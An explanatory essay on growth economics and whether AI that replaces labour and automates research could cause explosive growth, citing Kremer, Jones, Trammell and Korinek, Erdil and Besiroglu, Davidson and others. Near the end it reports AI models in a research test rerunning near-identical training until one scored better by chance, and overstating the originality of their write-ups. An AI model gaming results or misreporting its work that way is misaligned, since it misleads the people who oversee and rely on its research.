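Kremer's model also explains why the acceleration would end. Families can have only so many children, so once technology improves fast enough, population growth falls behind and incomes rise. Higher incomes at first allow more children to survive, but beyond some point they are associated with smaller families. Economists have offered several reasons: parents give up more income for each hour of childcare when wages are high, they spend more on each child's education, and women's wages rise relative to men's.

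This change to smaller families is called the demographic transition. Davidson dates it to about 1880 in the developed countries. Before then, extra output led to a larger population. Afterwards, people became richer and better educated as output grew, but had fewer children. Extra output could still pay for more machines and research, but it no longer increased the labour force.

The timing fits reasonably well. Models with the full loop begin to overpredict income growth in frontier economies around 1900, soon after fertility fell there. They begin to overpredict growth in world output about sixty years later, when world population growth was near its peak. In Kremer's data, the 1980 population of 4.45 billion should have grown by about 2.3% a year, but it grew by 1.8% a year over the next decade. Growth fell short because people were richer and had fewer children, not because of war or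 famine.

### Steady growth from harder ideas

Losing the link from output to people doesn't fully explain why growth became steady. World population kept rising, and if the growth of technology were still proportional to the number of inventors, it would have kept speeding up. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones developed in the 1990s, adds that ideas get harder to find. In a simple version,

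$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,\frac{R}{A^{\beta}}$$

where *R* is the number of researchers and *β* measures how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. If *β* were zero, a fixed number of researchers would produce constant growth, and a growing number would produce accelerating growth. With *β* above zero, growth is constant only if *R* rises as fast as $A^{\beta}$. That requires

$$\text{growth of } A = \frac{\text{growth of } R}{\beta}$$

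For example, if *β* is 3, research effort must grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%. If technology temporarily grows faster than that, $A^{\beta}$ grows faster than *R* and progress slows. Doubling the number of researchers once therefore speeds up growth only for a time. Technology eventually ends up about 26% more advanced than it would have been, but growing at the old rate. If a fixed share of people do research, *R* grows with population, so long-run growth depends on population growth. With a constant population, growth would fade towards zero.

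Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how strong these diminishing returns are. They divided US spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has fallen somewhat. TFP growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. From these figures they estimate a *β* of 3.4 for the economy as a whole.

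They found the same pattern in most of the narrower cases they examined. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips still have a *β* of only 0.2, because all that research produced an enormous improvement. For corn yields, *β* is between 4.5 and 7.2, depending on which research is included. An exception is one measure for cotton, which shows research becoming more productive.

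*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the usual reading of these numbers. It followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input have increased, while firms' growth after allowing for their patents has declined. Perhaps researchers still find as many useful ideas, but something else stops firms from profiting from them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes this as ideas becoming harder to sell. The average patent may also contain a smaller advance than it used to, which a count of patents would not show. Either way, the economy now gets less growth from each researcher. The cause matters for AI, though, because more research would help less if the obstacle comes after the invention.

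Even if the theory is right, population growth may have directly caused only a small part of recent growth. In Jones's rough accounts for the United States since 1950, output per person grew 2% a year, and population growth contributed only 0.3 percentage points of that. A rising share of people doing research contributed 0.7 points, more education 0.5, better matching of people and resources to jobs 0.3, and a higher employment rate 0.2. These other sources all have limits, since people can't spend their whole lives at school and not everyone can be a researcher. On Jones's numbers, 1% population growth alone would raise output per person by only about a third of a percent a year. The steady 2% therefore looks more like the result of a series of one-off gains than a natural limit, and growth could slow as those gains run out. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that this family of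 models correctly explains modern growth.

### Do harder ideas undermine the historical explanation?

If ideas get harder to find, the old loop was weaker than Kremer's simple equation implies. If we replace *cN* with $cN/A^{\beta}$, the population growth rate becomes proportional to $N^{1-\beta\theta}$, because *A* is proportional to $N^{\theta}$. Growth then accelerates only if *βθ* is less than 1.

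With *β* at 3.4, whether growth accelerates depends on how scarce land was. If *θ* is 0.1, a value Kremer considers for an economy with capital, the exponent is 0.66 and growth still accelerates. If *θ* is 1/3, the exponent is slightly negative and growth does not accelerate. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate *θ* at 0.54 for England before industrialisation, which would make growth slow down as population rose. Garfinkel warns that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters is estimated from recent data.

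This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain both prehistoric and modern growth with the same parameter values. The best reply is that the values could differ, because Bloom and colleagues measured modern research spending, while most early improvements came from farmers and craftsmen, for whom the easy discoveries may not have run out so quickly. Kremer calculated a *β* of 0.6, but partly by assuming that population growth had been proportional to population. Nobody has measured *β* for the distant past, so the loop is a plausible but unproven explanation of early acceleration.

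### Other explanations of the Industrial Revolution

Many economic historians attribute the rise in growth to a specific change in Britain or Europe. If they are right, the chance of another acceleration depends on whether a similar change can happen.

One long-standing explanation is that secure property rights and limits on royal power, especially after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, made it safer to invest. Bouscasse and colleagues cast doubt on the timing by comparing English wages with population. The plague halved the population after 1300, but by 1630 both wages and population had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If workers had become more productive in between, wages would have been higher in 1630. After about 1600 both rose together, which implies productivity growth of about 2% per decade. Growth thus began almost a century before 1688, though older institutional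 changes such as the decline of feudalism could still have mattered. Rich countries already have most of these institutions, so this explanation gives more reason to expect poorer countries to catch up than to expect rich ones to grow faster.

Other accounts emphasise knowledge and skills. The economists Oded Galor and David Weil argue that technological progress made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and taught them more, which led to further progress. The economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of why things work from practical instructions for making them (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) describes how careful measurement and reproducible experiments helped these two kinds of knowledge improve each other. More schooling can't keep producing jumps in growth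 forever, because lives are finite. But a new way to supply skill or make discoveries could produce another, and many people hope AI will provide it.

The economic historian Robert Allen argues that machines that burned coal to save labour were worth inventing first in Britain because wages there were high and coal was cheap. High wages still make it profitable to automate work, so on this account another acceleration depends mainly on whether the machines are good enough.

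Coal also removed a physical limit. Before steam power, most energy came from land, as food for workers and animals or as firewood. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that *θ*, the importance of land in production, fell from 0.54 to 0.29 between 1760 and 1860. Allowing for that fall, they find that English productivity growth rose to only about 5% per decade in the early nineteenth century. When they hold *θ* fixed, they get 16% from the same data. Much of the acceleration therefore came from escaping a bottleneck. This is an encouraging precedent for removing the next bottleneck, which may be human labour, but growth after that would depend on whatever input is scarce next.

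These accounts don't rule out the feedback loop. Bouscasse and colleagues find no productivity growth in England between 1250 and 1590, but the very slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply is within their margin of error. Perhaps a growing population made the breakthroughs more likely, and local conditions determined when and where they happened. Davidson adds that even someone who sees history as a few separate jumps has to explain why there should be no more.

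### Restoring the missing link

If the loop caused the earlier acceleration, and it broke because higher output no longer led to more people, then restoring the link from output to labour could restart the acceleration. An economy could do this without larger families if it could build machines that do what additional people used to do. Those people supplied both labour and new ideas, so the machines would have to do research as well as produce goods. If they did only routine production, progress would still depend on the number of human researchers.

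## How would AI that replaces labour restart acceleration?

Higher output already pays for more machines, but with no more workers to use them, growth eventually stops. For example, an economy might have 250 units of capital, produce 100 units a year, save a fifth of its output and lose 5% of its capital to wear each year. It would invest 20 units and spend 12.5 of them on replacements, so its capital would grow by 3%. If the workforce and technology stay fixed, and the production function has exponents of 0.3 and 0.7, output rises more slowly than capital, while the cost of replacements rises in proportion to capital. Growth stops when capital reaches about 489 and output 122, because replacements then use up all the saving.

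### When machines do all the work

If machines can do everything that workers do, a new machine no longer needs a person to operate it. Twice as many machines then produce twice as much, and the production function becomes

$$Y = AK$$

Economists call this the AK model. *K* now includes the computers and robots that supply the labour, and *A* is yearly output per unit of capital. If *s* is the saving rate and *δ* is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out each year, then

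$$\text{growth} = sA - \delta$$

The economy above started with an *A* of 0.4. If it kept that value after full automation, it would grow indefinitely at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Automation stops growth from fading, but growth is fast only if *A* is high or people save a lot. The table keeps depreciation at 5%.

| Yearly output per $1 of capital | Growth if people save 20% | Growth if people save 40% |
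|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3% | 11% |
| $1.00 | 15% | 35% |
| $1.75 | 30% | 65% |

Trammell and Korinek, in the September 2025 revision of their survey, also argue that firms would eventually build such machines even if they didn't become cheap, because wages rise as an economy gets richer, until a robot that can do any job costs less than the workers it replaces. The totals that Erdil and Besiroglu use give about $424,000 of capital per US worker. If capital earns 30% of income, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that a robot able to do everything a worker does would be worth building at any price below about $990,000. But a robot near that price would take a long time to earn enough to buy another, so full automation could be profitable long before it made growth explosive.

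### Automating research as well

The AK model holds technology fixed. Trammell and Korinek work out what happens when technology improves, and their results depend on whether machines take over production, research or both.

| What machines take over | What happens to technology | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Stays fixed | Settles at a constant rate, *sA* − *δ* |
| Production | People improve it at a steady rate | Keeps rising, but gradually |
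| Research | Improves faster for a time | Speeds up, then settles a little above its old rate |
| Production and research | Improves faster as machines multiply | Rises hyperbolically |

If AI automated only production and human researchers raised *A* by 1% a year, an economy growing at 15% a year would take 56 years for its growth rate to reach 30%.

Under the usual estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find, automating research alone has a smaller lasting effect. People would still have to make the goods, so output and the budget for research machines would grow too slowly to offset the rising difficulty of research. In Trammell and Korinek's example, population growth of 1% a year supports long-run growth in output per person of 0.33% before automation and 0.5% after it. Growth would also surge temporarily while investment went into machine researchers, and that surge might speed up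 the automation of everything else.

When machines do both production and research, accumulable inputs have increasing returns. Doubling the number of machines doubles output at a given level of technology. It also doubles the number of machine researchers, which eventually makes technology about 25% better under the estimate of diminishing returns that Erdil and Besiroglu use. Output therefore rises to two and a half times its original level. Each machine now produces more, so the next doubling comes sooner.

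In the earlier example of an economy growing at 15%, growth would reach 30% in about eight years instead of 56 if machine researchers multiplied along with all other machines and technology kept pace with them. Larger populations had the same two effects before the demographic transition.

### Three routes to 30% growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons to expect explosive growth, and increasing returns are the one they develop most fully. They allow for the possibility that doubling machines less than doubles output. If output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}$ at a given level of technology, growth accelerates when

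$$\alpha + \frac{1}{\beta} > 1$$

where *β* measures diminishing returns to research, as before. They put 1/*β* at 0.32, so growth accelerates if *α* is above 0.68. At exactly 0.68, doubling the machines raises output by 60% directly, and the 25% improvement in technology brings the total to a doubling.

Their next argument needs no technological progress. An economy could expand its AI workforce very quickly if each worker were cheap. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, their model gives growth of 30% a year if people save 20% of output, which many rich countries have done.

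This result is sensitive to its assumptions. Chips last only a few years, and with depreciation of 30% a year the saving rate would have to be 40%. At the upper end of the brain estimates, a worker would cost $150,000, and growth would be only 6% before depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu also leave out robots, though they mention that an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding costs about $100,000. Adding one per worker would cut growth from 30% to about 7%. However, they expect computing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper over the 10 to 20 years that capable AI might take to arrive.

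A larger problem is how little equipment the AI workers would have. Growth in the model is fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI workers and 30% into other capital, which gives each $15,000 AI worker about $6,400 of buildings and equipment. American workers have 66 times as much. Because the production function has a σ of 1, the AI workers in the model produce almost 19 times as much output from each dollar of buildings and equipment as people do today.

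Most estimates of σ between capital and labour are lower than that. If σ were 0.5, even free and unlimited AI workers could raise output per dollar of equipment only 3.3-fold. Starting from $0.40 of output per dollar of equipment, with 20% saving and 5% depreciation, growth could not exceed about 22%. That would still be extraordinary, but reaching 30% would also take better equipment or more saving.

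Erdil and Besiroglu's remaining argument concerns a one-off gain from automating many tasks in a short time. If machines could do a share *f* of tasks at almost no cost, and people and other resources moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by a factor of

$$(1-f)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With 90% of tasks automated (*f* = 0.9) and σ at 0.5, the gain is 100-fold. Moving all workers to the remaining tenth of tasks raises the labour in each task tenfold, and the abundant output of the automated tasks accounts for the other factor of ten. With half of tasks automated at the same σ, the gain is only fourfold.

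A 100-fold gain would have to arrive within about 17 years for growth to average 30% a year. The formula also assumes unlimited machine input, while Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers. They consider this the weakest of their three arguments, but it is the only one that works while people still do essential jobs.

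### How likely did they think it was?

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at "about even". They found that standard growth models usually predict explosive growth once AI can replace workers. But they thought regulation or scarce inputs might prevent it, and that the models might fail so far outside the conditions economists have tested them in.

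Davidson was more cautious in 2021. He gave a probability above 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and above one third that it would then cause explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives his headline figure of more than 10% by 2100, which is a lower bound. Elsewhere in the study, he estimates the probability at about 30%. That estimate already accounts for the chance that such AI never arrives, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as conditional on advanced AI.

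### What GATE adds

These arguments mostly compare an economy before automation with one after it. *GATE* (2025), a computer model from Epoch AI, simulates the years in between. Each year, an imaginary planner decides how much output to consume and how much to invest in chips, AI research and ordinary capital. As computing power grows and is used more efficiently, AI can do a larger share of tasks. These "digital workers" raise output, and the planner reinvests part of it. Tasks depend on one another, with a default σ of about 0.6, and expanding the stock of chips quickly costs more.

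Growth in these simulations passes 20% well before full automation. Epoch AI then tested whether this would still happen if AI developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors doubted how much work AI would ever be able to do, and workers who lost their jobs never moved to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth was 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive around full automation.

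The simulations are much less convincing about timing. They imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, and they predict 23% growth in 2027, which Epoch AI itself calls extremely unlikely. The model's planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would take over much of their work. Real investors stood to gain from the same opportunity but put in far less. They may have been too cautious or known about obstacles that the model leaves out.

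One such obstacle is physical work. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets software replace human labour in every task without robots or other extra equipment. GATE also omits technological progress outside AI, which could make it underestimate growth. Letting AI speed up that progress would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the planner's calculations can't handle. GATE therefore describes the automation of production much better than the automation of research in general, and models of production automation usually predict that growth levels off after full automation.

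In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell criticises how GATE links computing power to automation. The model assumes that some amount of computing is enough to automate everything, then fills in the share of tasks automated with less. He sees little evidence for either step. He also doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. Someone who has to discuss a subject on a call may prefer to write the email about it herself, even if AI could write it faster, because writing it prepares her for the call. AI would then save her no work until it could also handle the call, at which point it would take over both tasks at once. Gains from automation might therefore come later and more suddenly than GATE predicts.

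### Does the result depend on a knife-edge?

Samuel Hammond argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that explosive growth follows trivially from the assumptions. The AK model sets *α* to exactly 1, which economists call a knife-edge condition. If *α* were slightly lower, diminishing returns would eventually halt growth, and if it were slightly higher, output would accelerate towards infinity.

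He is right about the very long run, but small changes in *α* make little difference over a few decades. Suppose the stock of machines is growing at 30% a year, with 5% depreciation and no technological progress. If *α* is 0.95 instead of 1, the stock's growth falls to 26% after it has multiplied tenfold and to 23% after a hundredfold, so people would become enormously richer before growth faded.

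The exact value of *α* matters even less if technology improves. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, so *α* is 0.95. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with one and a half times when capital earns a third of income. Technological progress of 1% a year would eventually support growth of 20%, but reaching that rate could take a very long time. If output per dollar of capital began at $0.40 and people saved 20% of their income, growth would take about a century to reach even 10%. The resource limit therefore doesn't rule out fast growth, but fast growth would come soon only if the first machines were already very productive.

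Automating research lets growth accelerate even when the returns to research, 1/*β*, are lower. Hammond expects that as the number of AI researchers grows, these returns will fall below the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use. But with *α* at 0.95, growth accelerates as long as 1/*β* stays above 0.05. Ideas would have to become harder to find more than six times as fast as in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate before growth stopped accelerating.

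The same charge applies to models of steady growth. Davidson points out that most theories in which the economy generates its own technological progress need a knife-edge condition to produce constant exponential growth, so a steady 2% a year is no more natural a prediction than an explosion. He discusses one model that avoids the problem, in which new firms keep appearing and spread research spending ever more thinly. Hammond relies on a similar idea when he argues that increasing returns within firms need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. But Davidson notes that in the model he discusses, the number of firms grows faster than the population, and banning new firms would send output to infinity.

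Hammond also suggests that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, so its percentage growth slows over time. That is a reasonable way to project the present economy. In a fully automated economy, however, growth is *sA* − *δ*, so adding a fixed amount to *A* every year would keep raising the growth rate.

The can-opener complaint is harder to answer, because nearly everything in these models follows from the assumption that machines can do all the work, and they contain no evidence for it. Hammond expects AI to bring a large but temporary rise in growth, though he struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long.

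### More machines or better lives?

An economist who reviewed Davidson's study doubted that multiplying machines would raise living standards enough for explosive growth. Self-driving cars could replace every driver, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster and might cause more traffic. Faster travel needs a new invention. The reviewer thought 30% growth very unlikely, though more plausible for a decade than for a century.

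Erdil and Besiroglu accept part of this argument. They agree that a second earth full of people would double world output without making anyone richer, whereas doubling the number of AI workers would require the same number of people to consume twice as much. But they reply that people could consume a great deal more even with existing technology. Raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people in their own country would multiply output many times over. If average income rose a hundredfold, from $10,000 to $1 million, growth of 30% a year could continue for almost 18 years.

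Machines could supply many of the goods and services that rich people buy, but they could not give everyone a house in the best part of town. Without new products, multiplying workers could therefore explain a surge in growth better than decades of rapid growth. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth would be much harder if AI failed to speed up research.

### How much rests on one theory of research?

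More broadly, Trammell argues that people who study AI and growth rely too heavily on Jones's semi-endogenous model. In that model, only a shortage of researchers holds technology back, so automating research removes the obstacle by assumption.

In "Schumpeterian" models, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, the obstacle is instead the incentive to invent. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit from it until a competitor brings out something better. If inventions came too quickly, that period would be too short to repay the cost. Trammell sees a hint of this among AI companies, which spend heavily on new models and soon lose customers to a rival's better one. In many Schumpeterian models, equipment is already the only input to research, so adding machine researchers changes nothing. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, partly automating research even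 slows growth, because invention takes two stages and speeding up one shortens the time during which the firm responsible for the other can profit.

Jones's model also sets no limit on what a sudden surge of researchers can achieve, which Trammell thinks must be wrong. A factory could bring in any number of engineers, and there would still be a limit to how much they could improve an assembly line in five minutes. But this mistake could make the model either too optimistic or too pessimistic. The limit exists partly because people are slow to share what they know, and a single large AI system might coordinate its work far better than thousands of separate researchers. Trammell still considers Jones's account the closer of the two to the truth.

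These doubts weaken the case for hyperbolic growth more than the case for fast growth. Trammell and Korinek find that even if technology improved only at a constant rate, the growth rate would keep rising once machines did all production. It would rise slowly, though, so growth in the first few decades would depend mostly on how quickly machines could build more machines and generate the income to pay for them.

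## Could automating research be enough?

In the standard models, automating research without automating production raises long-run growth only a little. Computing may be an exception, because once AI does research, better algorithms and chips let the same budget run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, calculates how much of the work AI would have to do before growth accelerated.

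### The condition for an explosion

The model has four kinds of work: producing goods, improving software, improving computer hardware and improving all other technology. AI does a share of the tasks in each, written $f_Y$, $f_S$, $f_H$ and $f_A$ respectively, and people do the rest. Each kind of research has its own *β*, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Capital earns a share *α* of income, so labour earns 1 − *α*.

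The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips the economy has bought, how powerful they are and how efficiently software uses them. AI researchers call the product of these three "effective compute". Better software and chips raise effective compute, which speeds up research into still better software and chips. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips.

To see when these loops are strong enough, suppose that effective compute grows at a rate *x* while the number of people stays fixed. The input to software research then grows at $f_S x$, and software improves at $f_S x/\beta_S$. Hardware improves at $f_H x/\beta_H$. Spending on chips grows in step with output, which gains $f_Y x$ from AI's work in production and $f_A x/[(1-\alpha)\beta_A]$ from better technology elsewhere. (Dividing by 1 − *α* allows for the extra machines and buildings that a richer economy can afford.)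 Growth accelerates if these contributions add up to more than the original *x*:

$$f_Y + \frac{f_S}{\beta_S} + \frac{f_H}{\beta_H} + \frac{f_A}{(1-\alpha)\beta_A} > 1$$

Davidson and colleagues set $\beta_S$ at about 1, $\beta_H$ at 0.2, $\beta_A$ at 3.1 and labour's share at about 0.6. With these values, doubling research input eventually makes software twice as good, hardware 32 times as good and other technology 25% better. The table gives the share of tasks that AI must do for growth to accelerate.

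| Where AI does the work | Left side of the condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5*f* | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6*f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5*f* | 20% |
| Software research only | *f* | 100% is exactly on the edge |
| Production only | *f* | 100% is exactly on the edge |
| Other research only | 0.54*f* | Not even 100% is enough |

The last two rows match the older models. The low thresholds come almost entirely from hardware.

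They also depend on σ being 1, which lets abundant AI labour in a few tasks make up for scarce human labour in the others. If σ were 0.5, unlimited AI labour in 13% of tasks could raise output by only about 32%, and growth would then stop accelerating unless AI took over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough.

### Faster computing or a faster economy?

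The 17% and 20% thresholds apply to an explosion in computing. If AI only researched software and hardware, computers would improve faster and faster while the output of everything else stayed the same. AI must also work in production or in other research to speed up the rest of the economy.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues therefore combine full automation of software research with 5% automation in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. With the values above, the left side of the condition is 1.33, of which software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, production 0.05 and other research 0.03. The total stays above 1 until $\beta_S$ reaches about 1.5, so the result doesn't need an especially favourable $\beta_S$.

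With AI doing so little outside software research, effective compute would have to grow extremely fast to produce explosive economic growth. Once investment and other technology had caught up, output would grow only about 8% as fast as effective compute (in continuously compounded rates). For output to grow 30% a year, effective compute would have to increase about 30-fold each year.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that effective compute now increases about tenfold a year. They multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing per dollar by a 2.5-fold rise in investment and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, then round down. Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long while world output grows by only 3%, because spending on chips would soon take up the whole economy. In the model, investment grows no faster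 than output, so more of the growth in effective compute has to come from better software and hardware.

Automating even 5% of the work in production would be a large step. If AI already did that much and σ were 1, tenfold growth in effective compute would directly add about seven percentage points a year to economic growth. The world economy grows by only about 3% a year. So either AI does much less than 5% of this work today, or the remaining human tasks already limit what it adds.

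Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to turn any hyperbolic growth from self-improving AI into an S-curve. The simulation keeps *β* fixed throughout, although research would probably get harder more quickly as software and chips approached physical limits. The six-year figure is best read as a sign of how fast the loops could run at their present strength.

### How quickly does AI research get harder?

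Many researchers report the returns to research, *r*, instead of *β*. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains *r* as the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. In steady growth, *r* equals 1/*β*. If AI did all software research and the stock of chips stayed fixed, progress would accelerate when *r* was above 1.

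Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, or 1.33 doublings. The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives an *r* of 1.07. Other estimates use the same method in fields with longer records.

| Field | *r* | *β* | Reported by |
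|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 1.20 | Tadepalli |
| AI software, several measures combined | 1.07 | 0.93 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.91 | Forethought |
| Image recognition | 1.26 to 1.4 | 0.71 to 0.79 | Tadepalli; Forethought |
| Language models | 1.89 | 0.53 | Tadepalli |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 0.29 | Forethought |
| Chip technology | about 5 | 0.20 | Forethought |

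Most of the software estimates are close enough to 1 that modest errors would change both the answer and the speed. Suppose efficiency is growing 2.5-fold a year when AI takes over all software research. With chips fixed, the hyperbolic equation puts the singularity about 17 years away if *r* is 1.07, 6.5 years if it is 1.2, and just over 2 years if it is 1.89. If *r* is 0.83, progress slows instead. A jump in the pace of research at the moment of automation would bring all three dates closer.

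The data can't narrow this range much. Tadepalli's 95% interval for *r* runs from 0.45 to 2.52, mainly because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. The most relevant measure tracks how much less computing AI needs to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, but it is based on the prices of a small set of publicly available models over a short period.

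The estimate for chips is well above 1, but it may overstate what automation could do. Forethought notes that an *r* of 5 counts all the inputs to hardware research, including equipment. If thinking makes up 60% of those inputs, the return to more researchers alone is about 3. Using 3 instead of 5 in the condition raises the threshold for hardware research alone from 20% to 33%, and the threshold for automation everywhere from 13% to 18%. Forethought makes further adjustments in both directions and settles on about 4. Hardware research also needs physical experiments that take time, and the condition has no term for delay.

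### Would there be enough computing power for experiments?

Automated AI research needs chips both to run the AI systems that come up with ideas and to test those ideas. Computing power has grown along with staff, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to people may have come from more and larger experiments.

Suppose people and computing power each account for half of research input, with a σ of 1 between them. Computing power has grown 3.75-fold a year on Genewein and colleagues' figures, not counting gains in efficiency. Total research input has therefore grown faster than staff numbers, which lowers *r* from 1.07 to 0.84. If the stock of chips were fixed, only the researchers' half of the input could multiply after automation. That halves the effective return to 0.42, which is far too low for software research alone to sustain acceleration.

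The limit is stricter if σ is lower. At 0.5, with both inputs equally important, even unlimited AI researchers could only double the pace of research. At zero, more researchers would achieve nothing without more chips. Tadepalli cites a study by Whitfill and Wu whose estimates of σ range from zero to values at which researchers could easily substitute for chips, so we can't yet tell from the evidence how serious the problem is.

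Better algorithms reduce the computing power some experiments need, and AI researchers might choose their experiments more carefully. After allowing for limited computing power, Forethought cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for *r*. It estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, rising to about 75% if AI also improves chip technology and about 90% if robots build the chips too. These probabilities exclude the effects of regulation and other human obstacles.

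OpenAI's researchers already seem short of computing power. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power assigned to one group of Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. This suggests that researchers had other experiments waiting for computing power, though it doesn't show how valuable those experiments were.

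### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Most estimates of *r* treat many weak researchers as a substitute for a few strong ones. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The October 2026 paper therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

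AI has to keep improving in both efficiency and capability. If it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit total output. If it only becomes more capable, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more tasks, leaving less AI labour for each. Efficiency gains play the role that population growth played in Kremer's model, because they increase the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

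The efficiency condition is the familiar one, with *r* at 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli starts from the length of tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The evaluation organisation METR found that this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. With σ at 0.61, the return on capability is 3.45, and anything above 1 is enough.

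Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only reflect how much published estimates vary. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

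The model leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments, and these limits would make an explosion less likely. It also holds the number and quality of chips fixed, so it omits the feedback loops that contribute most to meeting Davidson and colleagues' condition. Both papers estimate that the returns to software research are near 1, but their agreement is weak confirmation because Tadepalli's estimate relies partly on Davidson and colleagues' figures for staff growth.

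The capability estimate is large but uncertain, because it assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it and that AI research as a whole resembles METR's tests. If long, open-ended projects are difficult for reasons other than length, capability may be the bottleneck after all. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR update, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

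### What AI does in AI research now

AI already does a lot of work inside the leading companies. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent work for every human workday. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that in October the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff gave them, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

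The 46% isn't an estimate of $f_S$, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and presumably choose ones that suit the agents. The figure also covers only tasks of a few hours. Over the six months before OpenAI's September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

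*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could carry out a whole research project. Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

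After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how original the results were. A person would have had to check everything, which would have reduced the time saved.

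Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data and still couldn't match its result. So the difficulty lay in implementing the idea as well as in coming up with it. This is only one task, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

A separate study gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. In a summary of the study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, and so miss much of what researchers do.

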